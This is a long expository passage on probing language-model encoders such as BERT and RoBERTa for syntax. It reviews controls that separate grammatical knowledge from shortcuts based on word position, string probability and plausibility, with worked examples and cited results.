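For their other check, Wu and Ettinger removed function words, such as articles and prepositions, which mainly mark grammatical structure. "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike" becomes "man wearing yellow scarf rides bike", and its Verb-Ob partner becomes "man wearing yellow scarf bike rides". The content words keep their order, so rough cues from position survive, but much of the information about where phrases begin and end is lost. In the full Verb-Ob sentence, for example, the "a" in "scarf a bike" shows that a new noun phrase has started. Without it, "scarf bike" could be a compound.

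Accuracy fell on all four tasks for Skip-thoughts, GenSen, BERT and RoBERTa. The drop was substantial for BERT and RoBERTa on the three reordering tasks, but the probes kept a considerable part of their original accuracy. Wu and Ettinger conclude that the embeddings provide both finer syntactic cues and coarser cues from the positions of content words. They also warn against treating the detection of reordered words as proof that an encoder represents syntax.

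That warning is justified, because the result shows that a probe can succeed with much of the grammatical marking removed. But it doesn't show that the remaining accuracy comes from a superficial shortcut, because the order of content words is itself part of English syntax. Anyone who knows that adjectives come before nouns can see that "scarf yellow" is wrong, even without an article. The remaining accuracy on Mod-Noun could therefore come from the rule that the task is meant to test.

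The drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because without function words even the "normal" sentences are not normal English. If an embedding has a general anomaly signal, both versions of a sentence might now trigger it, so it would no longer distinguish them. The encoders' training data also contained few such sentences, so the embeddings may be worse for reasons unrelated to the loss of syntactic cues.

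The probes trained without function words also raised fewer false alarms on unaltered sentences in seven of eight comparisons. The rate for RoBERTa's Agree-Shift probe fell from 22.1% to 4.9%. The exception was BERT's Verb-Ob probe, whose rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. Wu and Ettinger take the low rates as further support for a contribution from coarse word position. False alarms are a poor measure on their own, however, because most of the probes that had become worse at detecting anomalies also raised fewer of them.

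### Separating the cue from the error

A more direct approach is to build test sentences in which the suspected cue and the error vary independently. For a final verb and the Verb-Ob error, this requires four kinds of sentence:

| | Verb at the end | Verb not at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | This is the bike the man rides. | The man rides a bike. |
| Object before verb | The man a bike rides. | The man a bike rides every day. |

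A probe that only detects a final verb will classify "The man rides a bike" and "The man a bike rides" correctly and the other two incorrectly, so it will score 50% if there are equal numbers of all four kinds. A probe that detects the misplaced object should do well on all four. The researcher must not retrain the probe on these sentences, because the test is meant to show what it learned from the original data.

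Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, used a test of this type on expressions such as "day to day" and "face to face", in which a preposition joins two copies of a noun. They trained a linear probe on BERT's vector for "to". The probe had to separate these expressions from lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic", in which the two copies belong to different parts of the sentence. No noun occurred in both the training and the test data. From the fifth layer on, the probe was more than 90% accurate, while a classifier that saw only a context-free vector for the noun reached about 68%.

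Scivetti and Schneider then gave the probe scrambled expressions without retraining it. "Go room to room" became "Go to room room", "Go room room to", "Go to room" or "Go room to". If the probe had relied only on the choice of words, it should have kept accepting the scrambled versions. It often did in the first three layers, but in later layers it mostly rejected them, with the best results at layer 9.

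The probe's vectors in those layers must therefore reflect more than which words are present. It is less clear whether they reflect the construction's specific pattern, because all the scrambled expressions were negative examples and a probe that rejected anything unfamiliar would have scored 100%. Scivetti and Schneider found that the probe rejected "room to" and "room room to" at earlier layers than "to room" and "to room room", and they suggest this may be because the first two sound less grammatical. Its training data contained no ungrammatical sentences, so the probe would be detecting anomalies without having been trained to. A better test would add grammatical sentences with unfamiliar structures, which the probe should not confuse with the scrambled ones.

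A probe for SubN-ObN might rely on the typical roles of nouns instead of detecting the error itself. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) tests probes for subjects and objects on sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", where the onion is the subject by word order but the chef is the more likely subject from experience. Such unusual sentences are needed to tell which cue a probe uses, because either cue can give the right answer on ordinary sentences.

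### Encoders trained on shuffled text

The checks so far change the sentences that a probe receives. Another check changes the encoder's training text. An encoder that was never trained on normal word order can't have learned which orders are unusual, so whatever a probe extracts from it must come from something else.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that none stayed in its original place. In a milder version, they kept pairs of neighbouring words together and shuffled the rest. In a harsher one, they drew words at random from the whole collection, which also removed information about which words occur in the same sentence. They then froze the encoders and ran several probes on ordinary text. The last row of the table requires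 no trained probe, because the model itself chooses between a singular and a plural verb. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Normal order | Pairs kept together | Words shuffled | Random words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BShift | 81.8 | 75.4 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| CoordInv | 70.9 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| SOMO | 58.4 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Number of the subject | 85.1 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Links in the parse tree, found by a small neural network | 80.4 | 78.2 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
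| Choice of verb form | 91.2 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

Shuffling the words in the encoder's training text lowers the score on BShift, which swaps neighbouring words, by about 23 points. Keeping neighbouring pairs intact restores 17 of those points, although longer phrases are still mostly broken up. Much of the BShift score therefore seems to require only familiarity with common word pairs. CoordInv, which swaps whole clauses, gains little from the intact pairs.

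When the encoder is trained on shuffled text, the parse-tree probe loses only 11 points, while the score for choosing the correct verb form falls by 32, to not far above chance. The parse-tree probe even does reasonably well with the encoder trained on random words, which can't have learned anything about how words combine. A probe of this kind can itself learn syntax from its thousands of labelled sentences. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests without a trained probe reveal some syntactic failures that trained probes hide.

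#### Shuffled text still contains traces of order

The shuffled models still had access to some information about word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that the text was shuffled before RoBERTa split rare words into pieces. The pieces of a word therefore stayed next to each other in the right order, so the model could benefit from learning which positions are adjacent. In short sentences, shuffling also leaves some neighbouring words side by side by chance.

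Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear model to predict a word's position in an ordinary sentence from the encoder's vector for that word. They used different words for training and testing, so the model couldn't memorise where particular words tend to occur. R², the share of the variation in position that the predictions explain, was 0.68 for the RoBERTa trained on normal text, 0.60 for the one trained on shuffled text and 0.03 for a version without position embeddings, the vectors that encode each word's position. A linear probe can therefore recover rough positions from an encoder trained on shuffled text.

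This makes the shuffled RoBERTa a useful control for the shortcut described at the start of this section, since it encodes word positions but has had little chance to learn normal word order. If a Verb-Ob probe scored as well with this encoder as with the ordinary one, position alone could explain the score. If it dropped to near chance, as BShift nearly does, the ordinary encoder must contribute information about normal English word order. The version without position embeddings would be a second control, because it can't use order at all.

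#### A conflicting result from 2026

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, tested the shuffled RoBERTa again with a simpler tool, the structural probe. It applies a linear map to the word vectors so that the distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the parse tree. Connecting the closest words then gives a predicted tree. The best probe recovered 81.5% of the links with BERT but only 9.3% with the shuffled RoBERTa. Sinha and colleagues had found 69% to 79% for the shuffled RoBERTa on two collections of text, using neural networks as probes.

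The structural probe found essentially nothing in the shuffled model, since its 9.3% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve. A tree over n words has n − 1 links, and there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of words, so a random tree gets 2/n of the links right on average. For 20 words, a typical length for a newspaper sentence, that is 10%. Vigneaux and colleagues also found that the probe's accuracy no longer depended on the distance between words, and they conclude that the patterns in ordinary models are not artefacts of the method or the text.

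The 9.3% result supports the suspicion that the more powerful probes had learned much of the syntax themselves, but it is surprisingly low. Many grammatical links in English connect neighbouring words, so a probe that could read positions should beat random guessing just by joining neighbours. Ravishankar and colleagues found that positions were readable in the shuffled model, and that a different simple probe came closest to its usual accuracy on links between neighbours. Either the structural probe can't use positions in the form this model stores them, or a technical problem affected the experiment. Running the same code on a RoBERTa trained on normal text would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison models were BERT and four others. Without that test, the 9.3% is weak evidence about what the shuffled encoder lacks.

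### Nonsense words

A probe that doesn't rely on position may still use the meanings of words to predict how they fit together. In "The chef chopped the onion", the meanings alone show who did the chopping. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this cue by replacing words in ordinary sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical type. One resulting sentence begins "I povicated your briticists very much". The word endings and remaining function words still reveal the structure.

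They trained two probes for parse trees on normal text and tested them on these sentences with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The first probe learned to build whole trees. Its accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, although with BERT it stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that had only context-free word vectors and positions. The second, the structural probe, was scored by the correlation between its predicted distances between words and the true ones. BERT's lead over a baseline that always predicted the most common tree for a given sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell slightly below a baseline that linked each word to the next.

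Both probes had therefore used word meanings to some extent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the encoders lack syntax. The probes may be at fault, since they were trained only on normal sentences and nothing in that training discouraged them from using meaning. Invented words also break into unfamiliar pieces, which could make an encoder's vectors worse in general. Random real words of the right part of speech, as in Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", would avoid this problem.

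The same method could be applied to the four perturbations from 2021, but the expected result differs for each. An invented example sentence is "A blick wearing a dorvy plim snades a frop."

- With Agree-Shift, "snades" becomes "snade", and the missing ending still marks the error. A probe that detects agreement should keep most of its accuracy.
- With Verb-Ob, the sentence ends in "a frop snades". The article and the verb ending still show that the object comes first.
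- With Mod-Noun, "a dorvy plim" becomes "a plim dorvy". Unless the ending of "dorvy" identifies it as an adjective, the new phrase could be a normal compound, so a low score would be no failure.
- With SubN-ObN, "blick" and "frop" change places. Neither version is odd, since nobody knows what blicks and frops can do, so the correct score is 50%.

### Which check excludes which shortcut

| Check | Shortcut it can exclude | What remains possible |
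|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unaltered text | A cue that is also common in normal sentences, such as a past-tense verb | The probe has few false alarms because it calls almost everything normal |
| Overlap between false alarms | Entirely unrelated cues in each probe | Some sentences are odd in several ways at once |
| Removal of function words | Dependence on function words alone, if accuracy survives | The probe uses either rough positions or real rules about the order of content words |
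| Test sentences that separate cue and error | The particular cue, such as a final verb | The probe uses a different cue that nobody thought of |
| Scrambled test sentences without retraining | The choice of words alone | The probe rejects anything unfamiliar |
| Encoder trained on shuffled text | Position without knowledge of normal order, if the score drops sharply | The ordinary encoder contributes only familiar word pairs |
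| Nonsense words | Word meanings and typical events, if accuracy survives | The probe uses position or word endings |

For a Verb-Ob probe, the most useful combination is the four-way test with final verbs and the encoder trained on shuffled text, since both directly test whether the probe relies on word position. The nonsense-word test matters more for SubN-ObN, where a probe is more likely to rely on which nouns are typically subjects. Word position doesn't provide a shortcut for Agree-Shift, and a researcher should first check that the unaltered sentences contain present-tense verbs.

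## Separating grammaticality from probability and plausibility

A probe that passes the checks on word position may still respond to something other than grammar. People mostly write correct sentences, so ungrammatical ones are usually improbable, and a corrupted sentence is nearly always less probable than its original. Many encoders learn by predicting text, so their vectors may well encode how probable a sentence is. A probe could use this information alone to detect several kinds of perturbation, and even to transfer between them.

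### Likely errors and unlikely correct sentences

An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. Wang and colleagues compare "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a correct sentence twice as long, about a key too rusty to fit into its keyhole. The first sentence contains a common agreement error but describes an everyday situation, while the second expresses an unusual thought, and each extra word lowers its probability. If the error makes the first sentence 100 times less likely than its corrected version, nine extra words with an average probability of one in ten would lower the second sentence's probability by a factor of a billion.

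Averaging the log probability over the words removes most of the effect of length, but not the effect of vocabulary and subject matter. Futrell (2026) compares two four-word strings in a set of slides. The language model GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", which makes the ungrammatical string about 64 times as probable.

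Some linguists doubt that language models have any notion of grammaticality because of such cases. Roni Katzir wrote in 2023 that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to them. As Li and Kim summarise the argument, likelihood and grammaticality are entangled in the training text, and it is not evident why training a model to maximise the likelihood of that text would separate them. Katzir's evidence included questions to a chatbot, which preferred a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one. But the model's vectors could contain the distinction even if the chatbot's answers don't reflect it, and a probe tests for this.

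### What string probability can show

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* defends the use of probabilities with a simple account of how text arises. A writer has a message m and usually expresses it according to the rules (g = 1), but sometimes makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is the sum over all messages and both values of g:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

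Let ε be the small probability of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make. If no other likely message is one error away from the string, the formula reduces to two approximations:

P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m)

P(sentence with one error) ≈ (ε/K) · P(m)

With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, an error divides the probability by 1,000. The table applies this to a common and a rare message.

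| Message | Correct sentence | Sentence with one error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Rare | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Within each row, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one. But the faulty version of the common message is also 1,000 times as probable as the correct version of the rare one, so no single probability cut-off separates correct from faulty sentences. GPT-2 shows the same pattern with real strings, assigning a higher probability to the faulty "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge".

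The account predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair should rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message. Tests on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs confirmed this, and the correlation generally weakened when the two sentences differed more in meaning. Differences in probability within a pair also correlated with differences in human acceptability ratings. Models chose the right sentence in about 80% of English pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences instead of pairing them, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even with adjustments for length and word frequency.

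The table shows that this poor separation would occur even if a model's probabilities reflected every error. A failure to find a cut-off is therefore not evidence that a model lacks grammatical information, although Evelina Leivada and colleagues had taken the poor separation as a sign that models fall short of people, who can judge a sentence without seeing a partner. The failure is also not evidence that a model's vectors represent grammaticality separately from the message, so that claim needs other support.

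The account is least accurate for errors that people make often, because it treats ε as roughly the same for all messages. Futrell's slides pair "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "The key to the cabinets are rusty", and the correct version is only about 3.25 times as probable. The second sentence breaks the same rule as "The key are rusty", but the plural "cabinets" makes the error common, so the penalty is small.

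Wu and Ettinger (2021) considered whether their probes might be detecting low probability instead of anomalies. They call some entanglement between the two "inevitable and unproblematic", since a grammatical error should lower a sentence's probability, and a model can lower it for the right reason only if it has some information about errors. On this view, a correlation between a probe's scores and string probability does not count against the probe. But they also note that a probe could appear to detect anomalies in a model that has no information about syntax and assigns probabilities only from which words tend to occur together. They left distinguishing these cases to later work, and their study includes no baseline based on string probability.

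### How closely do probe scores follow probability?

Wang and colleagues measured the relation directly for the probes they trained on randomly damaged text. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The ranges cover their six language models. The last column shows how well string probability itself separates good from bad sentences.

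| Benchmark | Correlation of probe score and string probability | AUC of string probability (95% intervals) |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLiMP | 0.23–0.31 | 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA | 0.34–0.47 | 0.62–0.70 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.09–0.30 | 0.49–0.56 |

The probe score correlates too weakly with string probability to be just a restatement of it. Some positive correlation is expected, because even a perfect grammaticality probe would correlate with anything else that helps detect errors. This may be why the correlation is highest on CoLA, where string probability detects errors best, and lowest on SyntaxGym, where it barely detects them.

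Wang and colleagues then gave the probe each sentence's string probability as an additional input, which did not consistently improve results across models or benchmarks. In a third test, they tried to predict string probability from the same layer's vectors with ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. They fitted it to ordinary sentences and tested it on the three benchmarks combined. The predictions explained 51% to 73% of the variation (R²), depending on the model and on whether they used the vectors of all tokens or only the last.

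The vectors contain a lot of information about probability, but the probe's scores correlate with it only weakly. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a vector has two independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1: g, which is higher for grammatical sentences, and m, which is higher for common messages. Let the log probability be g + 3m, so that it depends mostly on the message.

- A probe that uses only g has a correlation of 1/√(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32 with the log probability.
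- A regression on both coordinates recovers the log probability perfectly, with an R² of 1.
- Adding the log probability to the probe's input doesn't help, because the probe already has g.

The three findings are therefore compatible with a vector that contains both kinds of information in different directions, though none of them proves this alone. Adding probability would also bring no gain if the probe already used all the probability information in the vector. A weak correlation could also mean that the probe's score is a noisy copy of string probability. But a noisy copy should detect errors less well than the original, and these probes ranked sentences better than string probability did on most comparisons in all three benchmarks.

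This argument doesn't exclude the possibility that a probe could be estimating the log probability of the string minus that of the message. This difference would be close to zero for a correct sentence and log(ε/K) for a sentence with one error. But in the account above, it depends only on whether the sentence contains an error, so estimating it would not be a shortcut, even if we call it a probability.

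### Training on improbable correct sentences

A correlation is only observational evidence, so Li and Kim changed the relation between probability and grammaticality in the training data. In the "Counter" condition, they took the grammatical training sentences from the least probable 20% and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%. In the "Favour" condition, they did the opposite. They compared the probes from both conditions with probes trained on sentences chosen without regard to probability, and tested all of them on held-out BLiMP sets and on SCaMP, another collection of English grammatical contrasts.

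| Condition | Grammatical training sentences | Ungrammatical training sentences | Change in mean accuracy, range over 25 models |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Favour | Most probable | Least probable | −2.61 to +1.53 points |
| Counter | Least probable | Most probable | −3.19 to +6.12 points |

If the vectors contained information about probability but none about grammar, a Counter probe would wrongly learn that improbable sentences are grammatical, and its accuracy on ordinary test sentences should fall to chance or below. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points, in OLMo-2-7B, and rose in some models. In nearly all models, probes that succeeded with ordinary training data also succeeded with Counter data. The exceptions were the smallest models, where probability may account for more of the signal.

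The mass-mean probe makes this a demanding test because any difference between the means of the two training groups affects its direction. Suppose the vectors have one coordinate for grammaticality, with the value 1 or −1, and one for log probability. In the Counter data, let the grammatical mean be (1, −2) and the ungrammatical mean (−1, 2). The probe's direction is then θ = (2, −4), which gives log probability, the misleading coordinate, twice the weight of grammaticality. An ungrammatical test sentence at (−1, −1) would score 2, and a grammatical one at (1, 1) would score −2, so both would be misclassified.

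Since this didn't happen, probability must affect the vectors that Li and Kim used much less than grammaticality does. This is consistent with the high R² that Wang and colleagues found. Ridge regression can amplify a coordinate that varies only slightly, whereas the mass-mean probe weights each coordinate by the size of the difference between the groups. The two studies also used different layers.

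The modest accuracy of the original probes limits what the test can show. Even in the five strongest models, successful English probes were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a three-point drop in accuracy removes nearly a fifth of their advantage over guessing. For most models, accuracy fell by less than three points or not at all.

### Grammatical sentences about unlikely events

A sentence can also be odd because of what it describes. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on three sets of pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A probe that responds only to grammar should score neither kind of sentence higher, whereas the plausible sentence should have a higher string probability.

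The probes did substantially worse than string probability on these pairs. They are generally better than string probability at detecting ungrammatical sentences but worse at detecting implausible ones. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone that the probes are not just a less accurate measure of probability, since such a measure should have been worse at both. The probes may still have some sensitivity to plausibility, because they could do worse than string probability and still score above chance.

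Li and Kim tested whether probes for grammaticality are also sensitive to other properties, using 26 datasets. Six concern whether an event is plausible or conceivable, nine concern properties such as how easily a sentence evokes an image, and eleven concern factual truth. Probes fitted to grammatical contrasts succeeded on these datasets in 11.2% of combinations, and probes fitted to the other properties succeeded on grammatical contrasts in 11.5%. By comparison, probes fitted to one grammatical contrast succeeded on another in 55.9%. The overlap is therefore limited but not negligible, and it was concentrated in a few datasets.

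Li and Kim then tested whether implausibility stops a probe from detecting grammatical errors. SCaMP has a plausible and an implausible version of each grammatical contrast. Every sentence in the implausible version pairs a verb with participants of the wrong kind, whether or not the sentence is grammatical. They trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on both versions. If a probe rejected anything odd, it would reject all the implausible sentences and score 50% on them.

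Mean accuracy was only 1.06 points lower on the implausible sentences than on the plausible ones. The average change for each model ranged from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34. When a probe succeeded on the plausible version of a contrast, it also succeeded on the implausible version 90.2% of the time. So these probes still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when all the sentences are implausible.

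That rules out a probe with an all-or-nothing response to oddity, but perhaps not one whose score falls with every fault. Suppose a probe scores a normal sentence at 0 and subtracts 1 for a grammatical error and 1 for an implausible event. Plausible sentences then score 0 or −1, and a cut-off of −0.5 separates the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. Implausible sentences score −1 or −2, so the same cut-off classifies them all as ungrammatical. But mass-mean probing subtracts an average vector before classifying a sentence. If this average comes from the implausible sentences alone, their scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off of zero separates them perfectly by grammaticality. The test therefore excludes this kind of probe only if the same average is subtracted from plausible and implausible sentences.

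### Removing the shared direction

The partial overlap raises the question of whether a probe would still work without the component that it shares with plausibility and similar properties. Let θ be the direction of a grammaticality probe. Li and Kim computed a second direction, φ, in the same way from a dataset on another property, for example by subtracting the mean vector of implausible sentences from that of plausible ones. They then removed from θ the part that points along φ:

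θ_φ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

The fraction measures how much of φ the direction θ contains. With θ = (3, 1) and φ = (1, 2), θ·φ and ‖φ‖² are both 5, so the fraction is 1. Subtracting φ once leaves θ_φ = (2, −1), which is at right angles to φ because 2·1 + (−1)·2 = 0. Moving a sentence's vector along φ therefore no longer changes its score.

Li and Kim chose φ in three ways:

- "Tilt-all" uses the mean of the directions from all 26 datasets on other properties.
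- "Tilt-one" uses the one direction among these that is most similar to θ, in case averaging has weakened the signal.
- The control uses the mean of 26 directions from other grammatical contrasts.

Under the control, the probes could no longer distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, so removing a single direction is enough to disable a probe if it is the right direction. Tilt-all and Tilt-one barely changed success rates and accuracy, and the changes were again largest in small models. Li and Kim conclude that their probes detect a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability, in which grammaticality is the stronger part.

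The control makes this the most convincing of the plausibility tests, but Tilt-all does not fully remove the 26 property directions. It only sets θ_φ at right angles to their mean, so the probe's responses to the 26 properties cancel out on average. The probe could still give higher scores to plausible sentences if it also gave lower scores to, say, sentences that evoke a vivid image. Tilt-one fully removes one direction but may leave parts of the other 25. Li and Kim evaluated the altered probes only on grammatical contrasts. A stricter version would remove all 26 directions together and check that the probe no longer separates sentences by any of these properties.

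### What this means for swapped subjects and objects

Of the 2021 tasks, these findings most affect SubN-ObN, which swaps the head nouns of the subject and object. Most of its altered sentences are implausible rather than ungrammatical, so a probe that responded only to grammar would score 50% on a version without accidental number errors. RoBERTa's 85.9% is therefore evidence about roles and plausibility, and averaging it with the scores on the other three tasks into a "grammar score" would be a mistake.

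Wu and Ettinger reported a general anomaly signal in BERT. Probes trained on other anomalies reached up to 72.5% on SubN-ObN, which swaps the subject and object nouns. Number errors created by the swap may explain part of this, but the rest suggests that BERT's signal covers unlikely events as well as broken grammatical rules. If so, "general oddity" describes the signal better than "ungrammaticality". The grammaticality probes of 2026 rarely transferred to plausibility, but the studies differ in their models, sentences and criteria for success, so it is unclear whether newer models separate the two properties better than BERT.

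A researcher could settle this for any encoder by combining the swap with an agreement error. The table shows how three kinds of probe should classify the results.

| Sentence | Responds to grammaticality | Responds to plausibility | Rejects anything odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man rides a bike. | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| A man ride a bike. | Perturbed | Normal | Perturbed |
| A bike rides a man. | Normal | Perturbed | Perturbed |
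| A bike ride a man. | Perturbed | Perturbed | Perturbed |

The probe should be trained on sentences like the first two and tested on sentences like the last two, with the same average vector for both. A probe for grammaticality and one that rejects anything odd would perform identically in training. In the test, the grammaticality probe would label both sentences correctly, while the one that rejects anything odd would score 50%.

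A second test is to compute φ from original and role-swapped sentences and project it out of a Mod-Noun probe's direction. The altered probe would then give original and swapped sentences the same mean score, so its accuracy on SubN-ObN should fall to about chance by construction. The informative result is its accuracy on Mod-Noun. If that stayed high, the probe could detect misplaced modifiers without relying on the general oddity that Mod-Noun shares with SubN-ObN.

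### Surprise at a single word

None of these controls directly rules out a probe that responds to one very unexpected word. String probability combines all the words of a sentence, so it can hide a local surprise. If the words of a 20-word sentence average 4 bits of surprise (a probability of 1 in 16), an error that adds 10 bits at one word raises the average to only 4.5 bits. Differences in subject matter can easily change the average by more than that. A probe that detected such peaks would correlate only weakly with string probability. It could also still succeed in the Counter condition, because a probable sentence can contain a peak.

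The plausibility tests provide some evidence against this explanation. "Battle" is less expected than "award" after "The actor won the", and the implausible SCaMP sentences should contain many such surprises, yet they affected the probes only slightly. But a grammatical error may cause a larger surprise than an implausible noun, and neither study matched the two kinds of surprise in size.

The cabinets example suggests how to separate grammaticality from probability. After "The key to the cabinets", the ungrammatical "are" is fairly likely, while the grammatical "sings" is very unlikely. A probe for grammaticality should reject "are" and accept "sings", and a probe for surprise should do the reverse. In the annotated BLiMP sets, a researcher could measure the surprise at the word that reveals the error, then look for correct sentences with an equally surprising word.

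The same comparison is possible for BERT and RoBERTa. They don't directly assign a probability to a whole sentence, but one can hide each word in turn and record the probability the model gives it. Doing this for the 2021 perturbations would also supply the probability baseline that the original study lacked.

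## Finding where the signal arises and whether the model uses it

A probe can correctly flag "A man wearing a yellow scarf ride a bike" without showing that "ride" is the faulty word. Pooling hides the error's location, because the average of ten token vectors changes by the same amount whether an error moves one of them by 10 or all ten by 1 in the same direction. The vector at the final punctuation mark also hides it, because it mixes information from all the earlier words. To locate the signal, researchers have to examine individual layers, tokens or vector coordinates, which they call neurons or units. To find out whether the model uses the signal, they have to change the vectors and observe how the model's predictions change.

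### Layers: distance from ordinary text

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, measured how unusual token vectors are at each layer, without training a classifier on errors. They ran 1,000 ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus through a model and fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the token vectors of each layer. The surprisal of a new token vector y is then

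G = −log p(y | μ, Σ) = ½ d² + constant, where d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the ordinary vectors, and the matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far a vector is from the mean relative to this variation. For example, if two independent coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, a vector 2 units from the mean along the first has a d² of 1, but a vector 2 units away along the second has a d² of 4. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

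At RoBERTa's best layer, the eleventh of twelve, the faulty sentence had the higher surprisal in 83.0% of BLiMP pairs. BERT did best at layer 9 and XLNet at layer 6. In all three models, accuracy fell sharply at the last layer, which Li, Zhu and colleagues think is because that layer is specialised for predicting words. Wu and Ettinger probed only the last layer, so they may have missed information that was easier to read in earlier layers.

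To compare kinds of anomaly, Li and colleagues divided the mean difference in surprisal between anomalous and normal sentences by the standard deviation of that difference. They computed this "surprisal gap" for twelve sets of sentence pairs, nine of them from experiments on human readers. In RoBERTa, the gap appeared at layers 3 and 4 for morphosyntactic anomalies, which are wrong word forms such as "The cats won't eating the food". For most semantic anomalies, such as "The cats won't bake the food", it first appeared at layer 9. Sentences about merely unusual events showed no gap at any layer.

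Pairs such as "The pilot flew the airplane" and "The pilot amazed the airplane" are an exception to this order, because they differ in meaning but the gap appeared early. In BERT and XLNet, only the morphosyntactic anomalies produced a gap. An early gap could also mean that the error disturbs the vectors more, rather than that the model handles syntax first. Word frequency may also affect the gap, because in the lower layers rare words lie far from the centre of the Gaussian whether or not they fit the sentence. This is less of a problem for the sets from human experiments, whose designers controlled for frequency.

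The next table compares RoBERTa's accuracy by two methods on one set of each kind. The Gaussian method uses layer 11. In the other method, the model predicts the critical word from the rest of the sentence and is correct if it gives the normal word a higher probability than the anomalous one.

| Anomaly | Example of the change | Gaussian distance | Word prediction |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Morphosyntactic | casseroles disgust → disgusts | 97.1% | 95.7% |
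| Semantic | cats won't eat → bake | 84.1% | 100% |
| Untypical event | accuse defendants → sheriffs | 48.5% | 93.9% |

RoBERTa clearly distinguishes "defendants" from "sheriffs" when it predicts the word, although the sentence with "sheriffs" does not produce unusual vectors. A model can therefore encode information about an anomaly without placing the sentence far from ordinary text. If a coordinate has a mean of 0, the values 1 and −1 are equally far from it, so the Gaussian treats them alike, but a linear probe can easily separate them. This may partly explain why the Gaussian method scored only 43.2% on 44 pairs with reversed roles, such as a customer serving a waitress, while Wu and Ettinger's trained probe reached 85.9% on SubN-ObN with a larger RoBERTa. Many of the SubN-ObN sentences are also much odder than the one about the customer and the waitress.

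### Layers: swaps within and across phrases

Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, also avoided a trained classifier. They swapped words in sentences from the Penn Treebank and measured how much the vectors changed at each layer of BERT. For a sentence of T words with d coordinates per word, their distance is

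distortion = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

Z contains the word vectors of the original sentence, one per row, and Z̃ contains those of the altered sentence. Every coordinate is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. P⁻¹ puts the rows of Z̃ back in the original word order, so the formula compares each word with itself. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value near √2, or 1.41, means that the altered vectors are about as different from the originals as randomly drawn vectors would be.

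Suppose "yellow" has the vector (1, 0) and "scarf" has (0, 1), and after the swap "yellow" becomes (1, 1) while "scarf" stays the same. Only one of the four entries has changed, by 1, so the distortion is 1/√4 = 0.5. Without the reordering, the distortion would be 0.87, mostly because the formula would compare "yellow" with "scarf".

In one experiment, Alleman and colleagues swapped either two complete phrases or two word sequences of the same lengths that were not phrases. Swapping complete phrases distorted BERT's vectors less, including those of words that had not moved. This suggests that the vectors reflect phrase structure, but the extra distortion from the other swaps may come partly from the severity of the error. Exchanging "a man" and "a bike" leaves a grammatical sentence, whereas exchanging two fragments usually leaves a jumble.

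In their other main experiment, Alleman and colleagues swapped neighbouring words and related the resulting distortion to the words' distance in the parse tree. In the simplified tree for the bicycle sentence, "yellow" and "scarf" belong directly to the same noun phrase, so swapping them breaks no phrase boundary. Swapping "scarf" and "rides" breaks four: the boundaries of "a yellow scarf", the modifying phrase, the subject and the verb phrase. Swaps between words further apart in the tree caused more distortion, and this relation was stronger in deeper layers. It remained after they accounted for how often the two words occur together. Untrained networks didn't show this pattern, so it must come from training.

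Changes in attention (the weights that set how much each word's vector draws on the others) only partly explained the relation between distortion and tree distance. Four other pretrained transformers gave broadly similar results for neighbouring words.

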